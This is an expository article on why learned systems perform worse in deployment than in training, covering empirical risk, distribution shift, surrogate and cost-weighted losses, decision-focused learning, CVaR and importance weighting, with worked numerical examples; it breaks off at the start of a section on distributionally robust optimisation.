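# The gap between training performance and real-world behaviour of learned systems, and how far better loss functions can close it

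## What training minimises and what deployment requires

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays, a hospital's engineers collect X-rays that radiologists have already labelled and choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer then adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the labels. The hospital uses the finished function, called the model, on X-rays that nobody has labelled yet. Engineers build spam filters, credit scores and the language models behind chatbots in much the same way. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next word of a text.

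Learned systems often perform worse in use than on the data their developers had. This shortfall is the deployment gap. Many proposed remedies change the loss function, which scores how bad each prediction is. The loss is a natural place to start because training does nothing except minimise it, but the gap has several causes, and some are unrelated to the loss.

### Loss, risk and three sets of data

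The simplest loss for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, is the zero–one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over many cases is the error rate. It makes a poor training signal for a neural network because a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves every answer the same, so the error rate gives no information about which way to adjust the parameter. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to each category, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, 0.7 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives this loss from maximum likelihood, since the parameters that minimise the total loss are the ones that make the labels in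 the data most probable.

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss. With $n$ labelled examples, the empirical risk is the average loss over them:

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Ordinary training looks for the $f$ that makes this average as small as possible, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. What the developer would really like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over every case that might turn up. If inputs and labels come from a probability distribution $P$, the risk under $P$ is

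$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this expectation, because $P$ is unknown. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gets round the problem with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which replaces the expectation with the average over the training examples and assumes that whatever minimises the average comes close to minimising the expectation. Vapnik also assumes that inputs and labels come from a "fixed but unknown" distribution, that the training examples are independent draws from it, and that the cases the model meets later come from the same distribution. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, say there is no hope if the training and deployment distributions are unrelated.

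Even when the premise holds, a low empirical risk proves little by itself. A model that stores every training example and looks up the answer has zero empirical risk, but it can only guess on a new input. Vapnik showed that for ERM to work, the empirical risk must approach the risk for all the candidate functions at once. This is because training picks the candidate with the lowest average, and among many candidates one may have a low average by luck. His bounds tighten as the number of examples grows and loosen as the set of candidates becomes more flexible. They are of little practical use for deep neural networks. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, they would require an absurd number of examples, perhaps trillions, where thousands are often enough.

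So developers measure error on held-out data, splitting their labelled examples into three sets. They run ERM on the training set. They use the validation set to make choices that training does not, such as how large a network to use, when to stop, or which loss to minimise. They keep the test set aside until the end and use it to measure the final error rate, ideally only once, as the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* advises. The test set also has to be fairly large. With $n$ test examples, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the true rate to within about plus or minus one percentage point at 95% confidence, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

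Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together let a test score serve as an estimate of the risk: the test data are independent of the model, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. They add that the score need not use the training loss, so a developer may train on cross-entropy and report the error rate. All three conditions concern the distribution behind the test set. It is a further assumption that the data met in deployment, on a hospital ward or a road for example, follow the same distribution, and more test data of the same sort will not show whether that assumption holds.

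### Five parts of the gap

Suppose the system goes into use and its cases now come from a deployment distribution $Q$. Suppose too that mistakes have a real cost $c$, in money or missed diagnoses or whatever else the users care about, and write $C_Q(f)$ for the expected cost under $Q$. The distance between the number that training made small and the number that matters splits into three:

$$C_Q(f)-\hat R_n(f)=\underbrace{R_P(f)-\hat R_n(f)}_{\text{finite sample}}+\underbrace{R_Q(f)-R_P(f)}_{\text{change of distribution}}+\underbrace{C_Q(f)-R_Q(f)}_{\text{surrogate against cost}}$$

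This is a telescoping sum, useful for bookkeeping. $R_P$ and $R_Q$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the equation holds for any model.

The finite-sample term arises because the developer has only $n$ examples from $P$, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The distribution term would remain even with infinitely many examples, but it is bounded when the loss lies between 0 and 1. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper about people who adapt their behaviour to a classifier, uses this bound: the risk cannot change by more than the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The best possible model for $P$ is therefore at most twice that distance worse, under $Q$, than the best possible model for $Q$. The actual change in risk may be far smaller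 than the bound, and the risk may even fall. The surrogate term covers the difference between the training loss and the real consequences of errors. For example, plain cross-entropy penalises a missed tumour and an equally confident false alarm equally, although no hospital would consider them equally serious.

The loss and the cost are rarely in the same unit (one may be a logarithm and the other a sum of money), so subtracting one from the other usually gives nothing useful. In practice, the surrogate question is therefore whether the model that minimises $\ell$ also comes close to minimising $c$. The sizes of the terms also depend on the order of the steps. Switching from loss to cost before switching from $P$ to $Q$ changes the individual terms but not their total. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) writes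 the difference between benchmark and deployment performance as a similar sum, with one term for each assumption that fails. It warns that this split also depends on the order of the steps, and treats it as a rough ranking of what to test.

A fourth part of the gap comes from using the validation set repeatedly. Developers usually judge a model by its score on held-out data rather than its training loss, and every change they make in response to that score fits the model a little more closely to those particular examples. If twenty classifiers guess at random between two labels on a validation set of 100 examples, the best of them will score about 59% on average, although each has a true accuracy of 50%. A developer who keeps that classifier and reports its score will overstate its accuracy by about nine points. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same effect in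 competitions, where entrants who tune their models against a public leaderboard can keep climbing it while the models get no better. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, call this the adaptivity gap, the amount by which adapting a model to a test set makes the test error understate the risk. Its size on real benchmarks has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the example of random guessers.

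The fifth part is the system's effect on its surroundings. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a lender whose model links Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once loans depend on footwear, every applicant wears Oxfords, but nobody is any more creditworthy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. The deployment distribution then depends on the model, so $Q$ becomes $Q(f)$, and the gap gains a further term, $R_{Q(f)}(f)-R_Q(f)$, where $Q$ is the distribution before the model is deployed.

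### Kinds of shift

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift, but what a developer can do about it depends on the kind of difference. A joint distribution factors as $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the usual names for types of shift depend on which factor changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines these types compactly.

- Covariate shift: the inputs $P(x)$ change while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A classifier of cats and dogs learned from photographs and now receives cartoons.
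- Label shift, which doctors know as prevalence shift: the label frequencies $P(y)$ change while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. A diagnostic model comes out of a study with equal numbers of infected and healthy people and then screens the general population, to borrow an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).
- Concept shift: $P(y\mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ stays the same. An identical article is local news for a paper in one city and world news for a paper in another.

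Label shift is a plausible assumption when the label causes the input, as when a model infers a disease from its symptoms. When the input causes the label, covariate shift is the more natural guess. Real cases are often less clear. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones, diet or drinking, without detecting the disease at all. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists sub-population shift, which does not correspond to any one factor of the joint distribution. Here the data are a mixture of groups and only the proportions change, so average accuracy can fall even though the distribution within each group stays the same.

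Some restriction on the shift is necessary. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that people now call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". Unlabelled data from before and after the shift would then look the same, so no method could use them to detect the change.

So far, the shift from $P$ to $Q$ has been a single change. When a hospital replaces its scanner, the images look different from that day on, and an engineer can catch up by collecting and labelling a new batch. Under non-stationarity, the distribution keeps changing. $Q$ becomes a sequence $Q_1, Q_2, Q_3, \dots$, and by the time someone has labelled a batch from $Q_1$, the cases may be coming from $Q_3$. Some changes are slow enough to follow, such as the wear on a traffic camera's lens. Others are seasonal, as when a shop's recommender keeps offering Santa hats after Christmas. Spam is harder to follow because spammers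 rewrite their messages to get past the filter. In all these cases, no fixed data set stays representative, however large it is.

### A worked example: the same test at two prevalences

Label shift is easy to work through by hand. Take a diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 90% (it comes out positive for 90% of the people who have the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it comes out negative for 90% of those who do not). Its developers evaluated it on a group in which half the people were ill. In use, 5% are. Out of 1,000 people:

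| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with an alarm | 450 | 45 |
| Ill, missed | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy, with a false alarm | 50 | 95 |
| Healthy, cleared | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | about 32% |

With sensitivity $a$, specificity $b$ and prevalence $\varphi$, the share of correct alarms, or positive predictive value, is

$$\frac{a\varphi}{a\varphi+(1-b)(1-\varphi)}$$

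which *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* obtains from Bayes' theorem. At 5% prevalence that is 45 out of 140. A doctor who could trust nine alarms in ten now faces two false ones for every real one, with a test whose accuracy has not moved at all.

Accuracy doesn't change, because the test errs on 10% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, although the total variation distance of 0.45 between the two populations means it could have changed by as much as 45 points. The surrogate loss doesn't change either. If a model assigns each verdict a probability of 90%, which was the correct figure for the development group, its average cross-entropy is about 0.33 at both prevalences, so the distribution term in the telescoping sum is exactly zero. Yet correcting the probabilities for the new prevalence would reduce the cross-entropy to about 0.12, so a model can keep its score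 under $Q$ and still be well short of the best available for $Q$.

Accuracy is a bad guide to whether the test is still worth having, since a rule that declares everyone healthy would be right for 95% of these people. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, recommend expected cost instead. It multiplies the frequency of each class by the rate of each error within it and by the cost of that error, then adds up the results. If a missed case and a false alarm each cost one unit, the test costs 100 units per 1,000 people and the everyone-is-healthy rule costs 50. If a missed case costs twenty units and a false alarm still costs one, the test costs 195 and the rule costs 1,000, so the test becomes the better choice even though the model and the patients are the same.

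The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when prevalence falls. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but says they can vary with study design and population. A screening population may include more early, faint cases than a hospital ward, in which case the class-conditional distribution $P(x\mid y)$ changes along with prevalence.

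### What a different loss could reach

A "new loss" can mean replacing $\ell$, the score for a single prediction, or keeping $\ell$ and replacing the mean as the way to combine scores. Holland and Tanabe stress that the mean is only one property of the distribution of losses, and that it can be small even when results are very poor for a minority group or in rare events. A developer could instead minimise the average loss over the worst tenth of cases.

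Changing the loss can most plainly reduce the mismatch between surrogate and cost. If a missed case is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the loss can include that factor. Changing the loss can also partly reduce the finite-sample term. Vapnik's example is weight decay, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the empirical risk and so limits how closely training can fit the accidents of the sample, though more examples would also help. How much a better loss can help with a change of distribution depends on what the developer knows or will assume about $Q$. Under label shift, an estimate of the new prevalence is enough to reweight the loss, with no new labelled cases. Data from several hospitals may give some idea of which features remain predictive elsewhere. Without such knowledge or assumptions, a loss computed on examples from $P$ contains no information about $Q$, and under continuing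 non-stationarity even good knowledge goes out of date.

The loss does not account for overuse of the validation set, and having many losses to choose from can make this overuse worse, because a developer who tries twenty and keeps the one with the best validation score is partly selecting for luck. To account for the system's own effects, a loss would have to include people's responses to models that nobody has deployed yet. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that the available data generally do not reveal those responses.

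Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any of this works in practice, and they are hard to compare. A theorem holds wherever its assumptions do, but it can't establish whether a given hospital satisfies them. In a controlled experiment, researchers can train the same network on the same data and change only the loss, so any consistent difference in the results is due to the loss. But they usually choose the distribution shift too, and an artificial shift may be unlike those that occur in deployment. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) observes that machine learning traditionally relied on being able to run such experiments repeatedly at the scale of the system in question. Researchers who can only use smaller proxy models also have to ask whether the result holds at full scale. Comparisons of many existing models cover more variety and can show what tends to accompany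 accuracy on new data, but the models differ in so many ways that the cause is hard to isolate.

Observing systems in use shows the real gap, but with all five parts mixed together and the correct labels often late or missing. Raman and colleagues point out that samples of real conversations are enough to check whether a benchmark's questions resemble what patients ask, but that it takes behavioural studies and trials to find out whether patients act on the answers and whether their health improves. For language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools, much of the evidence consists of staged tests and reports of single incidents. One well-documented incident is enough to establish that a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires counting the occasions on which it could have happened and did not.

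## Theory: losses built from the costs of errors

Even if nothing changes after deployment, so that $Q$ is the same as $P$, and the developer has unlimited data, a system can still disappoint its users, because it was trained to minimise cross-entropy and they care about missed tumours, bad loans or late deliveries. One remedy is to write the costs of errors into the loss, but for simple yes-or-no decisions there is usually an easier way to get the same result.

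### What a surrogate loss guarantees

Besides providing a gradient, a surrogate loss can make training feasible. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that finding the function with the fewest training errors is computationally intractable for many classes of functions. The usual solution is to minimise a convex loss, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. If the model is also linear in its parameters, the average loss is convex in those parameters, and a computer can find its minimum.

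Let the true label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the sign of $f(x)$ be the predicted label. The margin $yf(x)$ is then positive when the prediction is right. The zero–one loss drops in a step from 1 to 0 as the margin becomes positive. Two-class cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, and the exponential loss, $e^{-yf(x)}$, decrease smoothly through the same point.

The swap is harmless if minimising the new loss still gives the best prediction for each input. Suppose an input's label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$, so the best prediction is $+1$ if $\eta$ is above one-half and $-1$ if it is below. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than one-half, the lowest expected loss among outputs with the wrong sign is strictly larger than the lowest among all outputs. For example, at $\eta=0.7$ the expected exponential loss of an output $a$ is $0.7e^{-a}+0.3e^{a}$.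 Its minimum is about 0.92, at $a\approx 0.42$, and no negative output gives a value below 1. The exponential loss meets this condition at $\eta=0.7$ and at all the other values, as does cross-entropy.

For such losses, Bartlett and colleagues prove that a model whose surrogate risk is near its minimum also has an error rate near its minimum. With the exponential loss, if the error rate exceeds its minimum by $\theta$, the surrogate risk must exceed its own minimum by at least $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$. A surrogate excess of 0.02 therefore allows up to 20 extra percentage points of error, and reducing the excess to 0.005 lowers that limit to 10. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that, near zero, the limit on extra error scales with the square root of the surrogate excess for smooth margin-based losses in general.

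The guarantee applies to models near the optimum and is little help in comparing two models that are not. Suppose one classifier is always right but gives the correct label a probability of only 51%, so its cross-entropy is 0.67. Another gives the correct label 99% on nine cases in ten and 40% on the rest, which it gets wrong. Its cross-entropy is lower, at 0.10, even though it makes more errors. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the only losses that rank every pair of models as the error rate does, on every data set, are the zero–one loss and versions of it that are rescaled or shifted by a constant for each label. A developer choosing between finished models should therefore compare the costs of their errors directly, even if cross-entropy was the right loss to train on.

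A more serious restriction is that the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues assumes the model can be any function. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the model must be linear. In it, 98% of the data lies very close to zero on a line, half at $x=0.01$ with label $+1$ and half at $x=-0.01$ with label $-1$. The other 2% lies far out with the labels reversed, half at $x=-1$ with label $+1$ and half at $x=1$ with label $-1$. A linear classifier that calls everything to the right of zero positive is wrong on 2% of cases, but minimising any classification-calibrated convex loss gives the opposite classifier, which is wrong on 98%.

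This happens because a convex loss keeps growing as a point gets farther onto the wrong side of the line. Tilting the line the right way barely reduces the loss on the central points, because they sit so close to zero, but it makes the loss on the outlying points large. The developer would at least notice a problem, since the trained model's cross-entropy is about 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. A curved classifier could get all four groups right.

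A better guarantee is possible when some linear classifier separates nearly all the data by a clear margin. Suppose the inputs are scaled to lie within distance 1 of the origin, and all but 1% of the cases are on the correct side of the boundary by at least 0.1. Minimising the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, over linear functions with that margin then gives a classifier with an error rate of at most 11%. Ben-David and colleagues show that no convex loss can improve on this kind of worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of two. Zhong gives bounds that compare a model with the best one in the class the developer is using, and these cover classes including linear models and small neural networks. The bounds include an extra term, the minimisability gap, which measures how much worse the best single model in the class does than if a different model from the class could be picked for each input.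 In the four-point example, that gap accounts for the entire loss of 0.69, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

### Changing the threshold after training

Unlike an error count, cross-entropy is lowest only when the model outputs the true probability of each label. A developer who knows these probabilities can work out the best action for any set of costs.

Let $p$ be the probability that a patient is ill. An alarm is a mistake with probability $1-p$, and silence is a mistake with probability $p$. If a false alarm costs $c_{FA}$ and a miss costs $c_{M}$, raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when

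$$(1-p)\,c_{FA}<p\,c_{M},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA}+c_{M}}$$

If a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, the doctor should act whenever the probability exceeds 0.1. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general rule, in which correct decisions may also have costs. *From Data to Decision* (2025) uses the simpler rule to decide when an optical network needs attention.

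Costs can also differ from case to case. In an example of Elkan's, a bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses 20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. To maximise its expected return, the bank should refuse a 10-dollar payment when the probability of fraud is above about 40%, a 100-dollar payment above 15%, and a 1,000-dollar payment above 4%. It can use the same model of the probability of fraud for every payment and change only the threshold.

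Weighting the loss reaches the same rule by another route. If the developer multiplies the loss on every ill patient by 9, then for a patient whose true probability is $q$ the ideal output becomes

$$\frac{9q}{9q+(1-q)}$$

which passes one-half exactly where $q$ passes 0.1. Dropping eight out of nine healthy patients from the training set has the same effect in theory. In the ideal case, then, the weighted loss buys nothing that a new threshold does not, and it ties the model to one ratio of costs. Elkan recommends training the methods he studied, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, on the data as they are and making the decision afterwards from the probabilities.

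The same method corrects for label shift once the new prevalence is known. The developer converts each probability to odds and multiplies by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. In the earlier diagnostic example, if both errors cost the same, the doctor should act on a positive result at 50% prevalence but not at 5%, where only about a third of positive results are correct. If a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the doctor should act on a positive result in both populations. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines the corrections for prevalence and cost in one threshold rule.

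This depends on the probabilities being right. A model is calibrated if, for example, one in five of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability turns out positive. This property of a trained model is distinct from the classification calibration of a loss. Many neural networks are overconfident, and the usual fix is to fit a correction curve on held-out data. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that applying the cost-based threshold to a recalibrated score gives the best decisions possible from the score alone.

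Deciding from the score alone limits how good the decisions can be. Suppose a model gives a score of 20% to a group of patients, half of whom have a 2% chance of illness and half a 38% chance. The model is calibrated on this group, since the average is 20%. If a missed illness costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, the rule is to treat everyone, and false alarms cost 0.80 per patient on average. Treating only the higher-risk half would reduce the average cost to 0.40, but no threshold on the score can separate the two halves. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this difference in cost the grouping part of the regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible decision.

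They tested six pre-trained language models on 14 hate-speech data sets with 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Isotonic regression, a simple recalibration method, led to better decisions than more elaborate recalibration methods and took the least computing time. Retraining the last layer of the network, or training a second model on top of the first, improved decisions further, but one such method took about ten million times as long as isotonic regression. Standard measures of calibration error poorly predicted how much recalibration would help, because a wrong probability does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

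The remaining argument for a cost-weighted loss is that it might teach the model to make better distinctions. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays and an image transformer on the CIFAR collections of small photographs, each with two methods. The first method used a loss that weighted a chosen class, such as pneumonia, 99 times as heavily as the others. The second used ordinary cross-entropy for training and applied the weights to the finished predictions. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which only the first had used in training.

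Ordinary training had the lower average weighted loss in every comparison: 0.749 against 0.805 for pneumonia over five runs, 0.024 against 0.033 for cats in CIFAR-10, and 0.211 against 0.214 for infiltration, a more common finding on X-rays. The effect on classifications was smaller, and there was none for two of the four lung and heart conditions.

Autor and colleagues attribute the result to the effect of heavy weighting on the gradient. At 99 to 1, the ideal output is already 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia, and 99% for a patient with a 50% chance. Learning to tell these patients apart hardly changes the network's outputs, so training does little to encourage it. The weights were extreme and both arms used standard training settings, so gentler weights or separate tuning might narrow the difference. Still, cost-weighting lost a comparison in which it ought to do well.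 A threshold is also easy to change when the costs of errors change, and easy to inspect if someone set those costs wrongly. Both are harder when the costs are part of the reward signal used to train an agent.

### Predictions that feed a larger decision

Many systems make predictions that a second program turns into a plan. For example, a delivery firm predicts the travel time on each road, and a route planner picks the quickest path. The standard procedure, "predict, then optimise", trains the predictor on squared error without taking the plan into account. Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictor on the quality of the plan.

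Let $t$ be the vector of true travel times, $\hat t$ the predicted one, and $w^*(t)$ the route that is best when the times are $t$, written as a list of ones and zeros for the roads it uses. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the loss as the extra time that comes from planning with the predictions:

$$\ell_{\text{decision}}(\hat t,t)=t^\top w^*(\hat t)-t^\top w^*(t)$$

This too is a regret. Take two roads whose true times are 10 and 11 minutes.

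| Predicted times | Squared error | Road chosen | True time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 and 10.5 | 0.61 | second | 11 | 1 |
| 5 and 16 | 50 | first | 10 | 0 |

The first forecast is off by about half a minute on each road and leads the driver to take the slower one. The second is off by five minutes on each but leads the driver to the faster one, because the choice depends only on which predicted time is shorter.

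Like the error rate, regret has a zero gradient almost everywhere and jumps where the choice flips. Changing 10.6 to 10.59, for example, leaves the driver on the second road, so the regret stays the same. Researchers therefore train on surrogate losses. Liu lists several, including SPO+, an early and widely used one. For these two roads, SPO+ is $\max(0,\,1+2(\hat t_1-\hat t_2))$, a hinge loss on the difference between the predictions. It is 1.2 for the first forecast and 0 for the second. On the first forecast, gradient descent moves the predictions in the right direction by lowering $\hat t_1$ and raising $\hat t_2$.

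Ordinary training with squared error can work just as well when a route's total time is the sum of uncertain road times, as it is here. The best route then depends only on the expected time of each road, and squared error is lowest at exactly that expectation. So a model flexible enough to represent the expected times, given enough data, will choose the best routes without ever having trained on them. Liu adds that in this case decision-focused training can need more data to perform as well, because the regret discards most of what each example reveals about travel times.

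A loss built from the decision helps when the model cannot fit the truth and has to be wrong somewhere. In Liu's illustration, one road has a fixed cost of 1 and the other's cost follows a curve in a variable $x$. The straight line with the smallest squared error fits most of the range well but implies switching roads at $x=4$, when the right place is about $x=1$. A line that fits worse overall can give the right switching point. Unlike ordinary training, a loss built from the decision prioritises accuracy where the choice is close.

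Some decisions call for a different target even from a perfect model. A shop that pays 2 for an item and loses 10 on every sale it misses should stock up to the 80th percentile of demand, and predicting average demand will usually leave it short. A loss that charges 8 for each unit too few (the 10 lost minus the 2 not spent) and 2 for each unit too many has a usable gradient and trains the model to predict that percentile. The shop could instead predict the whole distribution of demand, which is more than this one decision needs, and read off a new percentile when the wholesale price changes. The problem is harder when several products share constraints, and Liu reports counterexamples in which no single forecast of demand leads to the best order.

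Training on decisions has proved difficult in practice. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) find in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* that it often converges unstably even with good gradients, because the loss is flat in most places and very steep in a few. They use the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss to guide the updates, and fade it out as training goes on. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Gen-DFL* that training on decisions also struggles when a problem has many unknown quantities or when rare bad outcomes matter most. They get better results by training a model of the whole distribution and sampling from its tail of bad outcomes, which recovers some of the information that the decision loss discards.

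A more basic weakness of regret appears when the decision changes. The forecast of 5 and 16 had zero regret. But if the first road closes and a detour of exactly 12 minutes opens, a driver relying on the forecast of 16 takes the detour, although the second road takes 11. The forecast of 10.5 would have led to the right choice. Training on regret had not corrected the 16 because that error had never affected a choice.

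Larger experiments show the same thing, though not in every problem. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) trained route planners on a grid, then swapped the origin and destination without changing the road costs. Existing decision-focused methods became much worse, while squared error declined least. The paper also cut the capacity from 0.5 to 0.3 in a knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable items into limited space. This time squared error declined more, probably because packing depends on how the items rank, which the decision-focused methods had learned. So how much performance falls depends on whether the new decision still uses the part of the prediction that training for the old one improved.

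Most work in this area assumes a fixed batch of data and a fixed objective. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) provides the first guarantees for the case where both change over time. Its method smooths the objective and keeps updating as new data arrive, so the improvement comes as much from continued learning as from the loss.

### Replacing the average

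All the methods so far still minimise an average. Among the alternatives that Holland and Tanabe survey, the best known is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which came to machine learning from finance. Write $L$ for the loss on a random case and $q_\beta$ for the level that a share $\beta$ of the losses stay below. For a continuous loss,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\mathbb{E}\big[L\mid L\ge q_\beta\big]$$

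At $\beta=0.9$ this is the mean loss over the worst tenth of cases. On a training set, the developer sorts the losses and averages the largest $k$.

A model whose loss is 1 on every case has a higher average loss than one whose loss is 0.5 on 90% of cases and 4 on the rest (1 against 0.85), but a lower CVaR at 0.9 (1 against 4). Which model is better depends on whether a loss of 4 is acceptable. With the zero–one loss, the CVaR at 0.9 is ten times the error rate, up to a maximum of 1, so it ranks models with error rates below 10% exactly as accuracy does. CVaR adds information beyond accuracy only if the underlying loss distinguishes severe errors from mild ones.

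CVaR gives up average performance by design. It also uses little of the data at any moment. With 10,000 examples and the worst 1%, only 100 examples count, so the estimate is noisy. A good model has large losses on mislabelled examples because its predictions are right, so these examples tend to fall in the tail, and training concentrates on reproducing the labelling mistakes. Holland and Tanabe mention more robust variants for this reason. Averaging the top $k$ losses does preserve convexity, so for a linear model with a convex loss, every local minimum is still a global minimum, though the objective is not smooth everywhere. Spectral risks soften the cut-off by ranking losses from smallest to largest and giving higher-ranked losses more weight.

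Penalising variability directly can favour a worse model. One criterion in the survey adds the standard deviation of the losses to their mean, with lower scores being better. A model with a loss of 1 on every case scores 1. If its loss falls to 0 on a fifth of the cases and stays at 1 on the rest, the mean drops to 0.8, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.4 and the score worsens to 1.2. The improvement is penalised because the standard deviation counts losses below the mean as well as those above it. The criterion can also be non-convex even when the loss is convex.

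Unlike CVaR, robust averages reduce the influence of the largest losses. They suit data in which a few outliers would otherwise swamp the mean, and in theory they estimate the true average much more reliably than the ordinary sample mean does. However, they introduce some bias and are hard to optimise, because the quantity to minimise is itself the solution of another minimisation. They are also dangerous if the outliers are real. A hospital's largest losses may come from patients with a rare disease, whom a robust average would discount, or from clerical errors, which CVaR would focus training on. Someone has to examine the cases to find out which, because the two can't be distinguished from the losses alone.

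CVaR also equals the worst average loss over a set of reweighted versions of the training data, which links it to training for changed distributions. But the reweighting can only give more weight to cases that are in the data. A kind of patient who never appeared in the training set contributes nothing to the worst tenth, however badly the model would perform on them.

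## Theory: losses that reweight examples or prepare for the worst case

Conditional value at risk gives more weight to the training cases with the largest losses, whatever those cases are. If developers know how the mix of cases will change, they can also give more weight to the kinds that will become more common. Otherwise, they can specify a set of distributions they consider possible and train for the worst one.

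### Importance weighting

Let $p$ be the density of the training distribution $P$ and $q$ the density of the deployment distribution $Q$. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

$$w(x,y)=\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}$$

so a kind of case that is three times as common in use as in training counts three times. As Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain, the reweighted training loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. This works because the factor $p$ cancels when one averages $w\ell$ over $P$, provided that $p$ is positive wherever $q$ is. In the earlier diagnostic example, where prevalence fell from 50% to 5%, ill patients would get a weight of 0.1 and healthy ones a weight of 1.9.

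Developers who can't estimate $q$ often sort the examples into groups and make every group count equally. If there are $K$ groups and group $k$ has $n_k$ examples, each example in group $k$ gets the weight $1/(Kn_k)$.

A model that predicts the same constant $c$ for every case shows the effect of reweighting. The right answer is 0 for 90% of cases and 1 for the other 10%, and the loss is the squared error. ERM minimises $0.9c^2+0.1(1-c)^2$, which gives $c=0.1$. Weighting the two groups equally gives $c=0.5$, which is also the minimax choice because it makes the larger of the two group losses as small as possible.

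| Constant | Loss on the 90% group | Loss on the 10% group | Average loss on the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (minimax) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the mix of cases doesn't change, choosing the minimax constant over ERM's raises the average loss from 0.09 to 0.25. If the smaller group makes up a share $m$ of the cases in use, ERM's constant of 0.1 has an average loss of $0.01+0.8m$, while the minimax constant of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whatever the mix. The minimax constant therefore has the lower average loss only if the smaller group grows to more than 30% of cases. A developer who knew that the share would be 40% could weight the examples to match, which gives $c=0.4$ and a loss of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the minimax constant and 0.33 for ERM's.

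### Training for the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, replaces the single distribution $Q$ with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

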